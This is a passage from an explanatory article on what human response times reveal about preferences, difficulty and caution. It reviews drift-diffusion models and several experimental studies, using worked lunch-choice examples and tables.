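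A slow choice is much stronger evidence of indifference than a fast choice is of a clear preference. With noise and boundary both at 1, a decision takes less than 0.25 time units 9 per cent of the time if the options are equally good, and 24 per cent of the time if the drift rate is 2. It takes more than 2 time units 11 per cent of the time if the options are equally good, but only 0.3 per cent of the time if the drift rate is 2.

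The table shows how well the results agreed with estimates from the same people's choices.

| What the times were used to estimate | Correlation, drift-diffusion model | Correlation, slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of having less than the other person | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Dislike of having more than the other person | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Impatience | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Loss aversion | 0.36 | 0.64 |

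The crude method did better than the full model, probably because the model has several other parameters that are hard to estimate without data on people's choices. But the crude method averages over a tenth of the questions, and such an average cannot reach the extremes, so it makes unusual people look more ordinary than they are. The correlations are strong enough to rank a group roughly but not to infer much about one person.

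Slow answers were also less stable. People saw each gamble twice, and the median time was 2.36 seconds for answers they later reversed and 1.4 seconds for answers they repeated. Reversed answers were still slower after Konovalov and Krajbich controlled for the difference in value between the options, as one would expect if a person finds the same question harder on some occasions than on others.

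### When times reveal the preferred option

If the diner picks the sandwich on 60 days out of 100, an economist would usually infer that she likes it better. That inference depends on an assumption about the noise in her choices. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018; published 2021) gives an example in which the inference fails. A person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. Her attitude to risk varies from day to day, and she takes the sure payment 60 per cent of the time. But when she prefers the gamble, she tends to prefer it by a lot, so on average the gamble is worth slightly more to her.

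Response times help if she decides faster whenever the gap she feels at that moment is larger. Let p be the share of choices in which she picks the soup, and let F(t) be the share of her choices of a given lunch that she has made by time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she likes the soup at least as much as the sandwich, on average, if

(1 − p) × F_sandwich(t) ≤ p × F_soup(t) for every t

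The condition is that by any time t, the chooser has picked the soup at least as often as the sandwich. The choices made by time t are those in which the gap exceeded some size. Large gaps in favor of the soup must therefore be at least as common as equally large gaps in favor of the sandwich, whatever size counts as large. The average gap must then favor the soup or be zero. The observer can infer this without knowing how steeply times fall as the gap grows.

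In the gamble example, the person makes about 20 per cent of her decisions, all for the gamble, before she first chooses the sure payment. Only later does the sure payment become her more frequent choice overall. Neither option meets the condition, so an observer who relies on it draws no conclusion. An observer who only counts choices wrongly infers that she prefers the sure payment.

The condition is sufficient, but it would be of little use if real preferences seldom met it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the better option always meets it in data from a drift-diffusion model with fixed or narrowing boundaries, provided the evidence starts midway between them. Suppose the diner's drift rate is 1 toward the soup, the noise is 1, and the boundaries are at 1 for the soup and −1 for the sandwich, but habit starts her evidence at −0.8. She then picks the sandwich 66 per cent of the time,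 and by any given moment she is more likely to have chosen it than the soup. An observer using the condition would wrongly conclude that she prefers the sandwich.

If the gap varies symmetrically around its average, times can also rank two lunches that she has never compared. Suppose she picks soup over salad 80 per cent of the time. The gap is below zero on the other 20 per cent of occasions, so by symmetry it is more than twice its average on another 20 per cent. Those are her fastest choices of soup, and they make up a quarter of all her soup choices. Her soup time at the 25th percentile therefore comes from a gap of exactly twice the average. An observer can find the corresponding time for soup against sandwich at the percentile (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of occasions on which she picks soup. If that time is longer, the sandwich is closer to the soup in value, and she should prefer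 it to the salad. Comparing average or median times could give the wrong answer.

### Predicting new choices and reading other people

Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, tested whether response times help predict choices that people have not yet made. In two experiments, a drift-diffusion model fitted to choices and times predicted new choices better than the usual logistic model, which uses choices alone. It also predicted the new response times. Times could help when choices alone are uninformative. If a diner always picks soup over both sandwich and salad, her choices don't indicate whether she prefers sandwich or salad, but how long she hesitated over each choice might. However, Clithero changed both the data and the model, so the comparison alone does not show how much of the gain came from the times.

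People seem to make such inferences about one another. In an experiment in *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information* (Frydman and Krajbich, 2022), people in groups of eight took turns predicting which of two equally likely states was the true one. Each person had a private hint and saw the earlier predictions, but not the hints behind them. If each hint is right two times in three and the first two people predict A, the third should predict A whatever her hint, so her prediction reveals nothing about it. But if her hint favors B, she will feel torn and take longer. If the fourth person's hint also favors B, then after a slow A from the third person, the four hints probably split evenly, and A and B are equally likely. After a quick A, the hints probably split three to one for A, and A is 80 per cent likely.

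Frydman and Krajbich found that people who followed the majority did so faster when their own hint agreed with it. When others could see these response times, a person whose hint conflicted with the earlier predictions was more likely to trust the hint if the previous person had been slow. But average earnings did not rise significantly, because the information matters most when the first two hints are both wrong, which is rare. Earnings rose modestly in those rounds.

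The participants had no reason to hide their hesitation, because nobody's earnings depended on what others did, but bargainers do. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, found that buyers took longer to reject an offer the more they would have gained from it. A seller could infer from a slow rejection that the price was nearly acceptable, so buyers have an incentive to reject quickly. Response times may therefore stop being informative once people know that others are timing them.

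### Where the inference goes wrong

Several experiments found that people who decide quickly in *public goods games* give more to the group, which some researchers have taken as a sign that generosity is intuitive and selfishness takes thought. *Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking* (Gill and Prowse, 2022) cites a 2018 argument by Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund that the link may reflect mistakes instead. In the standard game, a selfish player does best to give nothing, so any mistake looks generous. Someone who can give between $0 and $20 and clicks at random gives $10 on average. If this explanation is right, quick players should look less generous than others in a game where the selfish choice is to give nearly everything. The paper also cites a 2015 study by Krajbich and others, who argued that the direction of the link depends on how attractive the selfish and cooperative options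 are. Sequential sampling models predict this, because people choose faster when one option is clearly better for them.

Differences in caution can also mislead an observer who compares people's response times. If two people have identical preferences but one sets a wider boundary, that person would take longer on average and seem closer to indifference. Older adults would often look less sure of what they want simply because they are more cautious.

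Ability and incentives also make response times hard to interpret. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2020), in *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, studied games in which a player gains by thinking one step further than her opponents. Choices that needed more steps took longer. But when the experimenters raised the rewards for reasoning further, players went through more steps and answered faster. Someone who used response time to measure effort would have wrongly concluded that higher rewards made players think less.

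Gill and Prowse show that longer response times can go with better or worse play, depending on whether the comparison is between people or between one person's decisions. In their experiment, 780 students played ten rounds in groups of three. Each student picked a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70 per cent of the group's average won $6. Students whose average time was a minute longer won about 6 percentage points more of their rounds. But when the same student met the same kind of situation more than once, taking a minute longer than usual went with a 6-point lower chance of winning. Students who habitually think longer seem to reason better, while an unusually long pause is a sign that the student has found that decision hard. Gill and Prowse warn that the second result doesn't mean people would do better if they were forced to hurry.

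An observer may also be using the wrong model. *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?* (Hellmann and Pachur, 2026) fitted a drift-diffusion model to 14 datasets with 1,388 people and 199,157 risky choices. The drift rate depended on how much people valued each gamble. Under this model, choices should be faster when one gamble is much better, but the datasets varied considerably in how far they showed this pattern. The model fit satisfactorily when people chose between two gambles that each had several possible prizes. It fit poorly for simple gambles and when people accepted or rejected a single offer, as in the $12 gamble above.

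The estimated preferences were still close to those from a model that ignored times, with concordance correlations of 0.73 to 0.87. This is reassuring for anyone who has both choices and times, but less so for anyone who has only times, because the choices seem to constrain the estimates.

### Measuring difficulty without a model of sampling

Times are an even worse guide to difficulty if people give up quickly on the hardest problems, as they should when they can see the difficulty in advance. Agranov and colleagues found evidence that people do this, so their experiments measure confidence as well as time. Participants must keep a provisional answer selected throughout, and their pay depends on the answer selected at a randomly drawn second, so the time of their last change is a good measure of how long they deliberated. Afterward they say how sure they are, and the experimenters sort each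 decision by whether its time and confidence are above or below the median. Among fast decisions, which time alone would group together, high confidence suggests that the person found the problem easy, and low confidence suggests that she gave up or never engaged with it.

Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, set response times aside and ask what other measures reveal. They allow a person to draw any number of samples and stop on any rule. They assume only that she ends up with some signal about the options, updates her beliefs correctly, and picks the option with the higher expected value. Difficulty is low if she has a good *understanding* of the problem, which they define as the average payoff she gets by choosing on the information she has.

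Researchers often use confidence or the randomness of choices as a measure of difficulty. Chambers and colleagues prove that even when these two measures agree with each other, neither has to agree with understanding. Suppose the better lunch is worth $1 more to a diner on 80 days out of 100, and $10 more on the other 20. One way of thinking always leads her to the better lunch on the $1 days but leaves her guessing on the $10 days, while another does the reverse.

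| | Right on the $1 days | Right on the $10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90% | 60% |
| Days on which her choice is random | 20 | 80 |
| Average gain over always taking the worse lunch | $1.80 | $2.40 |
| Average payment she would want for switching | $0.80 | $2.00 |

The diner who is right on the $10 days is less confident and chooses more randomly, but gets better meals. This conflict disappears if every right answer earns the same reward, as in most experiments on perception. Ranking problems by average confidence then gives the same order as ranking them by understanding.

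The last row is the measure that Chambers and colleagues recommend for other cases. After she has chosen, the experimenter asks how much she would need to be paid to take the other option. It works because the larger of two values equals their average plus half the gap between them:

payoff from choosing = (value₁ + value₂)/2 + |value₁ − value₂|/2

where both values are her estimates when she chooses. New information moves her estimates up on some days and down on others, but it cannot change what they are on average over all days. The first term is therefore the same, on average, however she thinks. The second term is half the payment she would want for switching, so a higher average payment always means a better understanding. In the table, the payment is $1.20 higher for one way of thinking and the gain is $0.60 higher.

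This conclusion holds whether the boundary is fixed or narrowing, and even if there is no sampling at all, which is an advantage over anything inferred from response times. But it requires payments that measure enjoyment accurately, and people often ask for more because they already have the thing they are giving up. The measure also doesn't reflect how long she took to decide or how precise her belief is. A diner who knows that two lunches are equally good and one who has no idea which is better would both switch without being paid.

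### Fitting the parameters

A researcher who assumes a drift-diffusion model can try to separate preference from caution. To fit the model, the researcher picks values for the drift rate, boundary, starting point and non-decision time, and calculates how probable each observed pair of choice and response time would be. Multiplying these probabilities over all trials gives the *likelihood*, and a computer searches for the values that make it largest.

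Some parameters can stand in for one another. The next table describes two people whose noise is 1.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate | 1 | 1.25 |
| Boundary | 1 | 0.8 |
| Non-decision time | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Average response time | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fastest tenth of responses | under 0.47 | under 0.66 |
| Slowest tenth of responses | over 1.76 | over 1.49 |

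Two people can have the same accuracy and average response time even if one has a higher drift rate, a lower boundary and a longer non-decision time. The higher drift rate makes up for the accuracy lost to the lower boundary, and the longer non-decision time offsets the time saved. Only their fastest and slowest responses can distinguish them. A short experiment yields few of these, and a distracted participant can easily produce some by accident. When Konovalov and Krajbich fitted all the parameters separately for each person without using the choices, the estimates reached the edge of the permitted range for 16 of the 39 people who chose between payment dates.

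*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* tested how well methods for interpreting response times work in practice. Seventeen teams received the same 14 datasets, each with two conditions, and had to infer, without being told, whether the experimenters had changed the ease of the task, people's caution, their bias or their non-decision time. The teams broadly agreed, although their choice of method affected some of the answers, and simple methods often did as well as complicated ones.

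Fitting is harder when the drift rate changes during a decision, as it does in the attentional model each time the person looks from one option to the other. Exact calculation for every sequence of looks has been slow, so many researchers have replaced the changing drift with its average over the trial. *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* (Liu, Fengler and colleagues, 2025) proves that this shortcut can give inconsistent estimates, which settle on a wrong value as the number of trials grows.

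The example has a single boundary at 1. Evidence drifts at a rate μ for half a unit of time and then only fluctuates. If a person responds at time 2, the shortcut treats the drift as a constant μ/4, so the expected evidence by then is μ/2. The expected evidence is the same for any response after the first half unit. The shortcut fits such a response best when μ/2 equals the boundary, which makes μ equal to 2. It fits an earlier response, say at time 0.4, best when 0.4μ equals 1, which makes μ equal to 2.5. The best-fitting rate for every trial is therefore at least 2, even if the true rate is far lower. With a true rate of 1 and 10,000 simulated trials, the shortcut gave an estimate of 2.6 and the exact method gave 0.996. The shortcut overestimates the rate because it averages the drift up to the response time as if that time had been fixed in advance, when noise helped determine it.

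In the attentional model, the shortcut underestimates how much weight people give to the option they are not looking at. The size of the error depends on the boundary and on how widely people's ratings vary, so comparisons between groups can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues simulated one group for whom the unattended option counted for 0.30 of its value and another for whom it counted for 0.35, with ratings that varied more in the first group. In 69 of 200 simulations, a test based on the shortcut wrongly indicated that the first group gave the unattended option more weight, an error the exact method never made. The problem does not affect the original estimate of 0.3 by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, because they fitted their model by simulation.

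### One slow choice, three explanations

Suppose the diner usually decides in about 0.4 seconds but today takes 0.8 seconds to choose the soup. As before, she draws a sample every 50 milliseconds, does not know how much the lunches differ, and starts with a belief of mean 0 and variance 1. On an ordinary day the soup is better by 1, each sample has a noise variance of 4, and she stops at 8.

The two lunches may be equally good today. She may instead be in a cautious mood and have doubled her boundary to 16. Or the problem may be noisy, for instance because she reads the menu's language badly, so that the noise variance is 8 and she has doubled her boundary to compensate. Each explanation makes a decision time of about 0.8 seconds typical, so the time alone doesn't favor any of them. The table shows what she would believe when she stopped under each explanation.

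| Explanation | Average decision time | Precision of her belief | Her estimate of the difference | Her confidence in the soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, stopping at 0.4 s | 0.39 s | 3 | 0.67 | 88% |
| Lunches equally good | 0.80 s | 5 | 0.40 | 81% |
| Cautious mood | 0.80 s | 5 | 0.80 | 96% |
| Noisy problem | 0.77 s | 3 | 0.67 | 88% |

Suppose someone takes twice as long as usual to choose between two lunches. If the lunches are equally good, the extra time has made her belief more precise but left her less sure of her choice. If she is being more cautious than usual, it has made her belief more precise and her more confident. If the evidence is noisier than usual, she needed the extra time to reach the same belief she would have had on an ordinary day.

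More observations would help separate the explanations. If the diner faced the same choice several times and had forgotten her earlier answers, she would pick the soup about half the time if the lunches were equally good, and at least 98 per cent of the time otherwise. A cautious diner would also be slow with an easy menu in her own language, whereas a badly translated menu would also slow other foreign diners. The observer could also ask how much she would want to be paid to take the sandwich. The diner should name the lowest sum if the lunches are equally good and the highest if she has been cautious.
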